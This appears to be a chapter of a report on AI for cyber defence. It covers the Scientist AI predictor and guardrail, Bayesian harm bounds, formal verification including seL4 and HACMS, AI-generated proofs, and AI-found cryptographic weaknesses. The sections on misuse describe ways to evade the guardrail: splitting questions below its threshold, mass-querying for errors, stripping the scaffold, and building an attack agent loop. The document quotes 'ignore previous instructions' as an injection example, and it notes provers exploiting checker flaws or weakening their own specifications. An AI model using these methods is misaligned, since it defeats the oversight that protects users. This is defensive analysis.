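In 2025 Bengio and colleagues named the two networks together Scientist AI. They renamed the part that answers questions from "AI Agent" to "inference machine", and they describe the whole system as non-agentic. The newer design has extra restrictions, such as keeping no memory between queries, but Bengio's reason for the old name still applies because people can still ask the system how to achieve a goal. The 2025 paper proposes using it to speed up science, to act as a guardrail on other AIs, and to help researchers find out whether it is possible to build a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). The paper also states that preventing misuse would take further measures.

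*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026) focuses on one component, the predictor, and its safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse.

### How the predictor would work

The first step is to label the training data. Software would record direct measurements, the results of executed code and mathematical proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. If a user of a hacking forum posts "this tool switches off the bank's alarms", the dataset would state as fact only that the user posted the sentence, and leave open whether the tool works.

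An ordinary language model learns to continue text the way people would, including people who lie or make threats. The predictor would instead learn to explain why people wrote what they did, and one possible explanation of the forum post is that the tool works. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that could explain the text, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. For every claim in the data, the Explainer must include the possibility that it is true.

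Labelling might also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI will read. The predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something somebody wrote rather than an instruction to follow. According to the 2026 paper, this would give only partial protection, because an attacker could still tamper with the training data or the labelling software.

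The second step is to weigh competing theories by Bayes' rule:

*P*(theory | data) ∝ *P*(theory) × *P*(data | theory).

The first factor on the right, the prior, is how plausible the theory was before anyone looked at the data. Scientist AI gives shorter theories a higher prior. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The second factor is how well the theory predicted the data. The result, called the posterior, is how plausible the theory is after the data are taken into account.

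In an example with invented numbers, an employee's account logs in at night from a new country. Before the login, the chance that a thief had her password was 1%. A thief would produce such a login with probability 0.6, and the employee herself, who sometimes travels, with probability 0.02. The posterior probability of theft is then

0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 23%.

Suppose a thief would copy the customer database tonight with probability 0.8, and the employee would do so with probability 0.05. The predictor averages over both theories and puts the probability that somebody will copy the database at 0.23 × 0.8 + 0.77 × 0.05, or about 22%. Using only the likelier theory would give 5%. This averaging is the main attraction of the Bayesian approach for a defender, because a system that commits to the likeliest explanation will tend to miss attacks that look like ordinary behaviour.

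Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every theory about the world, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it. The third part of the design restricts that training. Developers may reward the network for matching the posterior given a fixed dataset, but never for what happens after people use its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game to be right. An AI rewarded for the later success of its forecasts might also learn to make them come true.

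The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked, but the restriction forbids developers from selecting a predictor because of those effects. For example, they may not choose between two saved versions by comparing how they performed after release. The formal condition, consequence-invariance, requires that training favour the same predictor if two equally probable futures were swapped. If training would favour a different one, it contained a preference between those futures. The 2026 paper concedes that outsiders would find this condition difficult to test.

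The restriction is a disadvantage in security work, where attackers constantly change their methods. Observations made after release can enter the dataset only for a later training run. Until then, a defender would have to describe any new kind of attack in each query.

### The guardrail rule

The last part of the design is the scaffold, which decides whether to release an answer. People first specify a harmful event *H*. The scaffold gets the predictor's answer to the user's question, then queries the predictor twice more, for the probability of *H* if the user receives the answer and for the probability of *H* if he receives nothing. It compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

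excess = logit *P*(*H* | release the answer) − logit *P*(*H* | release nothing).

If the excess reaches a threshold *α*, the scaffold withholds the answer. Negative differences count as zero.

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the scaffold releases nothing and 1% if it releases the answer. The excess is

ln(0.01 / 0.99) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −4.60 + 6.91 ≈ 2.3.

A threshold of 1 allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. This answer multiplies them by about ten, so the scaffold would withhold it. The table applies the same threshold to other invented cases.

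| Harm if nothing is released | Harm if the answer is released | Excess | Decision at *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | Release |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 50% | 91% | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 90% | 95% | 0.7 | Release |

The rule is strict about harms that would otherwise be rare and lenient about harms that are already likely. The answer in the last row adds five percentage points to the chance of harm, far more than the answer in the second row, yet the scaffold releases it. A rule that weighed harms against benefits would use the added percentage points. Misuse that could kill thousands of people is normally very unlikely, so a designer probably wants a rule that is strict about rare harms in such cases.

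In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance that this is true at 55%, and the chance that telling the user so would lead to harm at 30%, so the scaffold withholds the 55% figure. The example doesn't give the chance of harm if the user gets no answer, which could change the decision. If it is 1%, the excess in log-odds is about 3.7. If it is 25%, perhaps because the user already has a good textbook, the excess is about 0.25, and a scaffold with a threshold of 1 would release the answer.

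A poisoner can also learn from refusals. If the scaffold answers when a recipe would fail and refuses when it would work, he can vary the recipe until he gets a refusal. Designers could prevent this by making the scaffold refuse all questions about making toxins, but then it would be less useful to people who treat poisoning.

The rule also poses a problem for defenders because it assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. That assumption is reasonable for a question about toxins, but less reasonable when an intruder is in the network and the scaffold must decide whether to approve cutting off a server, since every minute of inaction helps the intruder. The 2026 paper notes that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent would need a conservative fallback action.

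### The earlier bound

Even a well-chosen threshold is no use if the estimates of harm are too low. After the 2023 post Bengio looked for the strongest safety guarantees he could find, as he explains in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. One result was a bound published by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

They start from a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the guardrail averages the members' estimates of harm, it will underestimate the danger whenever the member who is right is in a worried minority. If it always follows the most worried member, it is safe but may block nearly everything, because some far-fetched theory will make almost any action look disastrous. Their compromise is to pick the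 theory *τ̃* with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm:

*τ̃* = the theory *τ* that maximises *P*(*τ* | data) × *P*(harm | action, *τ*, data).

The guardrail then uses that theory's estimate of harm as its upper limit. Suppose three theories disagree about whether an email attachment will damage the network if somebody opens it:

| Theory | Plausibility | Harm it predicts | Product |
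|---|---|---|---|
| A: the attachment is an invoice | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| B: it is an old, known virus | 0.3 | 20% | 0.060 |
| C: it is a new virus | 0.1 | 50% | 0.050 |

The average estimate is about 12% and the worst is 50%. The rule selects B and gives a limit of 20%.

The theorem is that, with enough data,

*P*(harm | action, true theory, data) ≤ *P*(harm | action, *τ̃*, data).

The proof relies on the true theory eventually becoming the most plausible one as data accumulate. From then on, the selected theory cannot be more plausible than the true theory. Its plausibility multiplied by its predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's, so it must predict at least as much harm.

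In the same example, the bound fails if C is true but the data have not yet made it the most plausible theory, because the real risk is then 50% and the limit is only 20%. Under the theorem, such failures eventually stop, but a defender cannot know whether that point has been reached. The theorem also holds only if the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero.

This version of the bound assumes that observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. Attackers fit this assumption poorly because they change their methods when a defence starts to work. The 2024 paper has a second version that drops the assumption, but its bound holds only with a probability the user chooses, and a higher probability makes the bound looser. A very loose bound causes the guardrail to block many harmless things.

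### The 2026 bound

A trained network only approximates the posterior, and its errors could happen to form a dangerous pattern. The bound in the 2026 paper concerns this possibility:

*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H*, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit people have set. The baseline is a system that never answers anything.

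All possible predictors can be sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the honest posterior. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of predictors in any one band that are dangerous before training, when the network's settings are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

If at most one in a billion predictors is dangerous at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

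The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share within each band is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>, and the overall chance is an average across the bands, so it cannot exceed that bound. The only difficult part is showing that *C*<sub>bad</sub> and *R*<sub>shell</sub> are small.

The case for a small *R*<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In an example from the 2026 paper, a guardrail is placed on a mental-health chatbot that gradually manipulates its users. Seriously harming 100 people might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversational turns per person, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

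The figure is so tiny because it treats the mistakes as independent. The theorem does not assume this, and the paper offers the figure only to give a sense of scale. One general misconception, such as underrating slow manipulation, could cause a predictor to make all 10,000 mistakes, which would then be about as likely as the misconception. The paper accepts that a systematic error of this kind would be dangerous, but argues that it would rarely happen to favour *H* and that training would tend to penalise the contradictions it caused.

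The argument that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training never rewards a predictor for bringing *H* about, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if they share some property that training rewards. Nobody can currently calculate *C*<sub>bad</sub> or *R*<sub>shell</sub>. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small by finding many dangerous predictors in a single band, but a failed search would not prove the claim.

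The argument needs some other things to be true as well:

- The honest posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail. If the data contain too little about a hazard, a perfectly trained predictor will underestimate it.
- Nobody must have rigged the dataset or the prior.
- People must have chosen a suitable *H*. The paper admits that defining harm well enough to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, though it maintains that an imperfect *H* is enough for its purposes.

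One can fairly object that the guarantee assumes most of what people want it to prove. For readers who doubt that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small, the paper argues that with enough computing power the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so in the limit it is as safe as the posterior. This argument does not depend on *C*<sub>bad</sub>, but it still assumes that the posterior is safe, and it holds only in a limit that no real system reaches. The bound is more useful for identifying what researchers would have to measure than for justifying trust in a particular system.

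### Whether it would stop misuse

The 2026 paper excludes deliberate human misuse, adversarial queries, and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, repeats that the argument does not by itself cover misuse. A later paper could not easily extend the argument to misuse, for several reasons.

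The bound covers harms that require many coordinated errors by the predictor, but a poisoner may need only one, such as the guardrail underestimating the danger of a single recipe. The paper also places isolated honest mistakes outside its scope.

Attackers also search for errors. The paper argues that with enough training, overconfident answers become rare on the questions people normally ask. Suppose they occur on one question in a million. An ordinary user will almost certainly never see one, but an attacker whose software submits ten million variations of a question can expect to find about ten.

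He can also divide his project into small questions. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold will release an answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5. If the effects of ten such answers add up, they raise the log-odds by 5 and the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 13%, even though each answer was below the threshold. The paper recognises that acceptable releases could combine in this way and suggests giving the system a total risk budget. A budget for each user would help only if the attacker couldn't open a new account whenever he used his up.

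Finally, the guardrail is separate from the predictor. By definition the predictor never declines to answer, and only the scaffold can withhold a number. Anyone who steals the predictor, or downloads it if its developer publishes it, can leave out the scaffold and ask it anything. Unlike a chatbot, the predictor has no trained refusals for a thief to remove, though removing them from a chatbot is easy. It has none because, according to LawZero, its training makes it neither sycophantic nor scheming, but not saintly either.

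In 2023, a reader commenting on *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* argued that preventing a machine from malfunctioning is a very different problem from preventing people from using it maliciously, and that bad actors could use an open-source version or build their own. The reader concluded that the best protection against a hostile state was for its opponents to have better AI.

The predictor can still be useful for defence. A company that runs a chatbot could use it as a guardrail to block some requests that the chatbot would have answered. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the AI can't easily get around it. They would also have it reject questions whose premises are contradictory or wildly improbable, since its estimates in such cases are unreliable and an attacker could exploit them. A bank could also use the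 predictor to estimate whether a login is fraudulent. The thief couldn't question the predictor, but could still shape the behaviour it analyses.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

The loop that Bengio and colleagues warned about, which makes an agent out of a predictor, needs only a short program. For a break-in, it might work like this:

1. A language model writes 200 commands that might help the attacker get into a server.
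2. For each command, the program asks the predictor how likely the attacker is to control the server an hour later if he runs it.
3. The program runs the command with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to the description of the situation and starts again.

The predictor has no goal and no memory here. The attacker put the goal into the question in step 2, and step 4 replaces memory. Every answer can be honest, and more accurate answers make the attack work better. Bengio and colleagues mention military and economic motives for building such an agent. They propose guardrails, security around the system, and laws, and stress that technical measures alone won't be enough.

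Defenders can run the same loop but ask instead how likely the intruder is to lose access. The resulting system would be an agent, but its goal would be written in plain code and the guardrail could check its actions. The 2026 paper recommends this arrangement wherever a system has to act.

Critics on LessWrong thought the 2025 paper drew the line between agents and non-agents too sharply. One pointed out that a network that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the move it grades highest, even though the network itself has not changed. So people learn little about a system's safety from knowing that it can be described as a predictor.

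A defender of the idea replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to bring about a particular result, even when people try to prevent it. If people change how they respond, such an agent changes its outputs to get the same result. An oracle's answer depends only on what is true, so the result changes if people respond differently. He agreed that a feedback loop could produce dangerous agency, but thought it was still valuable to have the option of not building the loop.

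This reply is good when the worry is an AI with its own aims, but much weaker against misuse. When people try to stop a criminal, he changes his questions and his program to get around them, so the criminal and the oracle together behave like the agent that the reply describes.

The critics also argued that a system trained without agency may need more computing power to reach the same ability, because agency seems to be useful for getting things done. Some suspected that the extra computing power could accidentally reintroduce agency, and nobody has measured the net effect. The 2026 paper responds to the concern about competitiveness by noting that the scaffold can search databases and run tools, so the complete system need not be passive. But the paper leaves the safety of such scaffolds to future work.

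### The concession about defence

Despite the dangers it describes, the 2025 paper considers reasons to build a superintelligent agent. One is that a safe agent "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system". Hostile actors could create such a system by turning a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, or a state could exploit an uncontrolled superintelligence as a threat. The paper argues that treaties and regulations can reduce these risks but cannot remove them.

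The strongest advocates of non-agentic AI therefore doubt that it could provide a complete defence. They also say that an attacker might build on the kind of system they propose. This concession applies only to an extreme case, not to ordinary crimes such as ransomware.

In the extreme case, the predictor would help people design the defending agent. Bengio and colleagues propose that scientists use it to find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. They think a predictor is better suited to this than an agent, which might hide weaknesses in the design to serve its own ends. If the research showed that such an agent could not be made safe, defence against a rogue system would depend on preventing anyone from building a rogue system in the first place. The paper doesn't explain what would happen if prevention failed.

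### What LawZero has built and tested

The 2025 paper proposes that, in the short term, researchers adapt existing language models into guardrails by training them to give short explanations and estimate risks. In the long term, they would train a Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that began by imitating people might have picked up their goals. The paper notes that researchers had tried the methods for approximating the posterior only on short theories in narrow fields, using networks much smaller than the leading AI systems.

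The 2026 paper is mathematical and reports no trained predictor. It specifies what the labelling software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it does not test experimentally whether current training methods can meet its requirements. It proposes that researchers present the same claim once as a fact and once as somebody's statement, to see whether the predictor distinguishes the two. They could also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Fine-tuning an ordinary language model on labelled data could give some early evidence, though the finished predictor would not start from such a model.

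These experiments were still proposals when LawZero announced the paper in July 2026, and LawZero said it was researching agentic extensions of the predictor. Neither paper measures how much misuse a Scientist AI guardrail would block. For now, evidence about guardrails has to come from filters developers have built on more conventional models.

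## Systems that only prove theorems, and the software they can secure

Theorem provers seem to be the safest kind of AI for a defender to use, because a simple program can check a proof from any source. A predictor's estimate of risk, by contrast, is useful only to someone who has reason to trust the predictor. Theorem provers can also make some attacks impossible, but only where people can define mathematically what they want to prevent.

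### How a proof removes an attack

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise description of how the program should behave.

Suppose a server receives messages from the internet. Each message begins with a number *n*, the length of the text that follows, and the server copies the text into a buffer, a block of memory with 64 places numbered 0 to 63. If the server copied 100 characters, the last 36 would overwrite whatever came next in memory, and an attacker who chose them carefully might take over the server. This is a buffer overflow. The program guards against it by checking the length first:

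```
if n > 64: reject the message
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = text[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that, whatever message arrives, the program copies text only into places 0 to 63. The proof has three steps:

1. If *n* is more than 64, the program rejects the message and copies nothing.
2. Otherwise *n* ≤ 64. The counter *i* starts at 0 and only increases, so *i* ≥ 0.
3. The program copies a character only while *i* < *n*. At every copy, therefore, 0 ≤ *i* < *n* ≤ 64, and place *i* is inside the buffer.

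Testing could not establish this, because 64 characters with 256 possible values each can form 2<sup>512</sup> different texts, which is too many to try. The proof covers all of them, including those no attacker has thought of yet. The prover writes the steps in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms that each one follows from the rules of logic and the meaning of the code.

The theorem concerns only where the program writes, so it would still be true if the program leaked data. For example, a message might claim to contain 60 characters but contain only five. The program would then copy 55 characters from beyond the message in memory, perhaps including a password, and a later part of the server might send them to the attacker. To prevent this, somebody has to think of adding a condition about where the program reads. A program that rejected every message would also satisfy the specification.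 The theorem also assumes that the chip works and that the compiler correctly translates the code into machine instructions.

### A verified kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel containing about 8,700 lines of C. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges, so a single bug in it can do unlimited damage. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. Gerwin Klein and colleagues first published their account of the proof, *seL4*, in 2009.

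Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification describes, which is much stronger than proving that it avoids one kind of mistake. The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what the kernel does, the middle description defines how, and the last is the C code. They showed that every step the C code can take matches a step that the middle description allows, and that every step the middle description allows matches one that the abstract specification allows. The C code therefore never departs from the abstract specification.

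Buffer overflows, crashes and several other common ways of breaking into a kernel are therefore impossible in the verified code. The proof makes no assumption about the programs that run on top, so it holds even when those programs are malicious. Later proofs showed that seL4 stops a program from changing or reading another's data without permission.

The last stage of the work, which connected the middle description to the C code, also revealed 160 bugs. Testing and other conventional methods had found only 16 of them. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable.

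seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume the correctness of the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM chips, and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They also assume that devices that write directly to memory work correctly, or that somebody has verified the software that controls them. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. The compiler was originally on the list, but on some types of chip an automatic tool now verifies its output.

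The proof took Klein and colleagues about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries that others could reuse. They expected a second kernel of the same kind to take six. If effort rose in proportion to code length, 11 person-years for seL4 would imply nearly 1,300 for a program of a million lines. One feature added later changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that the whole proof relied on.

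### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such proofs would stop real attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and then of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

Most of the helicopter's software remained unverified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how the engineers first moved the old software of the mission computer, which handles communications and the camera, into a virtual machine running on seL4. They then split it into separate compartments and rewrote the most critical ones in a safer programming language. They left the camera software unchanged in its own compartment, assumed that an attacker could break into it, and relied on seL4 to confine the attacker to that compartment.

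A red team (professional hackers hired to attack the system) tried to break in at each stage. They had the source code, the design documents and the analysis results, and they also attended design meetings, according to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*.

| Target | Where the red team started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original helicopter | Outside | Broke in within an hour, and could have crashed or diverted it |
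| Rebuilt helicopter, six weeks of attempts | Outside | Failed to break in |
| Rebuilt helicopter | Inside the camera's compartment, with full control of it | Could not get out or disrupt anything else |
| Rebuilt helicopter in flight, with people on board | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight |

The in-flight camera attack tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden (simulated) airspace. The virus on the USB stick tried to spread from the data logger to the rest of the mission computer. In its final report, quoted in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the red team found no memory corruption and no escape from a compartment in any formally verified component. It described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack".

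DARPA's *HACMS* claims that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera's compartment. This slightly overstates the result, because no single proof covered the whole helicopter. The engineers had proofs about the kernel and parts of the software connecting the compartments, and used an informal argument to link these to the security of the complete system. The red team's failure is useful evidence that this argument was sound, but the hackers were people with limited time, and AI can now search for mistakes much more cheaply.

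The defence used no AI, and the kernel blocked every forbidden access whether or not anyone had noticed the intruder. In terms of the speed argument, the attacker would have needed infinite time to spread beyond the camera.

### AI that writes the proofs

Until recently the main objection to all this was its cost. AI has changed that very quickly.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met them. The models succeeded at very different rates in three verification languages:

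| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Much of the difference is probably because Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, whereas Lean usually needs more of them written out. The tasks also differed between languages. The success rate on pure verification in Dafny, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

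Such benchmarks resemble exercises more than real software. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that programs in two earlier collections of Dafny problems averaged 19 lines. Proofs about real software may depend on facts established in distant parts of a large project, so *PROMISE* (2026) tests its prover on 223 theorems from seL4.

By the autumn of 2026 AI was verifying software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The proofs were based on existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Software turned each test into a specification, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. These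 details come from OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, which puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as long as the proof of seL4. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean, covering the code down to individual machine instructions.

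For the 123 libraries, Claude worked on compiled code that already existed, and the fuzz tests supplied specifications that people would otherwise have had to write. This matters most as a reply to the common complaint that verification is useless for old code because nobody will rewrite it. However, the specifications were modest, since a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Proving full correctness, as Klein and colleagues did, requires somebody to define the right answers.

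### Agents in a sealed space

The term "pure-theory system" describes what a system may output, but many of these systems behave like agents while working. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a language model proposes a proof step, fixed rules repair any mistakes in it, and the model then proposes another step from the current state of the proof. This loop makes the system agentic, but its affordances can be very limited, since it only needs to send text to a proof checker and read the reply.

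It seems more sensible to let the prover choose its steps freely in a sealed space, and release only proofs that have passed the checker, than to make it write the whole proof in a single attempt. A single-attempt system would be less agentic, but it would probably prove much less because it could not learn from its failed steps. The sealed space would be similar to the cyber ranges that Zhuo and colleagues proposed for agents that practise attacks, but much easier to seal, because a prover needs no network to practise on.

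The checker is the weak point, because training that rewards a prover for every accepted proof also rewards it for exploiting a flaw that makes the checker accept a false one. Lean had such flaws. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, published two reports in August 2026 on flaws in its kernel, the small program that checks proofs. He later wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including the kernel.

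Lean's developers responded by adding several independent kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them in an isolated environment. Claude wrote one of the new kernels under heavy human supervision, and proved that it could never accept a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Since Lean's compiler might also contain bugs, the developers used AI to translate the new kernel into Rust, which has a different compiler. A compiler bug would have to exist in both compilers to make both versions fail in the same way. Using different checkers is a practical answer to the problem of identical monitors that Nagaraj and Lee described. It is much easier to arrange for proof checkers than for predictors, because a checker is a small program with an exact job.

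### What the specification leaves out

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification matter relatively more. In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model translate some of Anthropic's code into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that this does not show that the code is correct. The model had written its own description of the code, and a proof covers only that description.

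A prover that writes its own specification can also make its task easier by specifying less. For the buffer, it could leave out the condition on reading, or assume that every message states its length correctly. The checker would still accept the proof, because the reasoning would be valid. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, therefore recommends tests before anybody relies on AI-written Lean code. It is safest if people write the specification, or at least read it, and the prover cannot change it. A specification is usually far shorter than the proof, but reading one well still takes skill.

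Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology, but hearing that a system has been "formally verified" does not make him much more confident in it, because people mean so many different things by the phrase. With seL4, a buyer can at least look up what the phrase covers, because the project publishes a list of verified configurations. Some of the properties do not hold on every type of chip.

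Even when the specification is good, the proof doesn't cover the people who use the system. Cofer and colleagues assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, since a military operator may have good reason to crash a drone. They concluded that there would be no straightforward remedy if an attacker took over an operator's identity. They also couldn't stop anyone from jamming the radio. The stolen password in the earlier example is the same identity problem in an office. Theorem provers can do very little about it, or about fraud, which mostly consists of persuading authorised people to do things.

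### Proofs about AI itself

Some researchers want to extend the method from ordinary software to AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should require powerful AI to come with a proof that it meets human requirements. The AI could find the proof itself. A year later David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Tegmark, set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

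- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model is the hardest part. The buffer program needs little more than a description of the chip. But a chatbot that must never help anyone poison a city would need a model that covers chemistry and what strangers will do with an answer, and nobody knows how to write such a model exactly. The scheme is much more plausible for an AI that controls a power station or designs a chip, because engineers already have good models in those areas. It also restrains only developers who use it, unless governments somehow require hardware to check for a proof of safety.

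Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest public attempt I know of to build the necessary tools. Dalrymple, its first director, had planned to fund specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that general-purpose AI had improved too quickly for this to make sense, so the programme would extend the tools instead. Nora Ammann has since become director and written a revised plan. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where people can write good specifications. ARIA's chief executive is Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS.

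### Theorems that help attackers

A theorem can be dangerous even if the system that proves it cannot act. The clearest examples come from cryptography, where security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard. A method for solving one of them is both a theoretical result and a means of attack.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST was evaluating HAWK at the time. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that experts had examined the scheme for two years, while the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. The discovery reduced the work needed to recover a secret key in the smallest test version from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about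 67 million. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. No production system was affected, so the discovery did defenders almost no harm and kept them from adopting a weak standard.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding the methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that NIST's newer post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now.

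Verification does not protect against this kind of discovery. A proof that a program implements a cipher correctly remains valid after somebody breaks the cipher. The HACMS engineers argued that only authorised commands could reach the flight computer, and they stated that this assumed nobody could guess the key.

The same research can help defenders. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three of them support the standards' security. The fourth describes an attack that is useless in practice because it would need a quantum computer and far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations.

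Whether a theorem helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly the other side can respond. Attackers can use a new method as soon as they have turned it into a program. Defenders have to replace the cryptography on every affected machine, and even that doesn't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted access to their findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. A system that only proves theorems would need the same restrictions. It could find a weakness and prove that the replacement was correct, but engineers, or agents with write access, would still have to install it.

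## Controlled tests of AI defenders in computer security

Researchers have tested AI on finding and patching software flaws far more than on other defensive tasks. These tests are fairly easy to score, because a program either crashes on a given input or doesn't. Tests of how well AI investigates or contains an attack have to simulate one, which makes them harder to build and usually less realistic.

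### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025, was the largest contest of this kind. Seven teams built systems that had to find flaws in open-source software and patch them without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in programs from 24 real projects, including the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws themselves so that the language models could not have seen them in training. Each task covered either a whole program or only a recent change to one.

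The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the teams could not touch their systems after deployment. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), adds that the systems had no internet access beyond approved language models and the resources needed to build the software. The systems could therefore run and edit programs freely, but only on copies. Their output was evidence and proposed patches, much like that of the sealed cyber ranges that Zhuo and colleagues recommend.

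*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include competitors and organisers, describes how the systems worked. All seven ran fuzzers, the tools that carry out fuzz tests. Fuzzers tend to get stuck when a program accepts only inputs with a complicated structure, and six teams used language models to get past this. The model read the code, worked out what kind of input the program expected, and wrote a short script to generate such inputs, which the fuzzer then varied. Five teams also built agents that tried to trigger flaws directly, using debuggers and other analysis tools. Even the agents' failed attempts went to the fuzzer as starting points.

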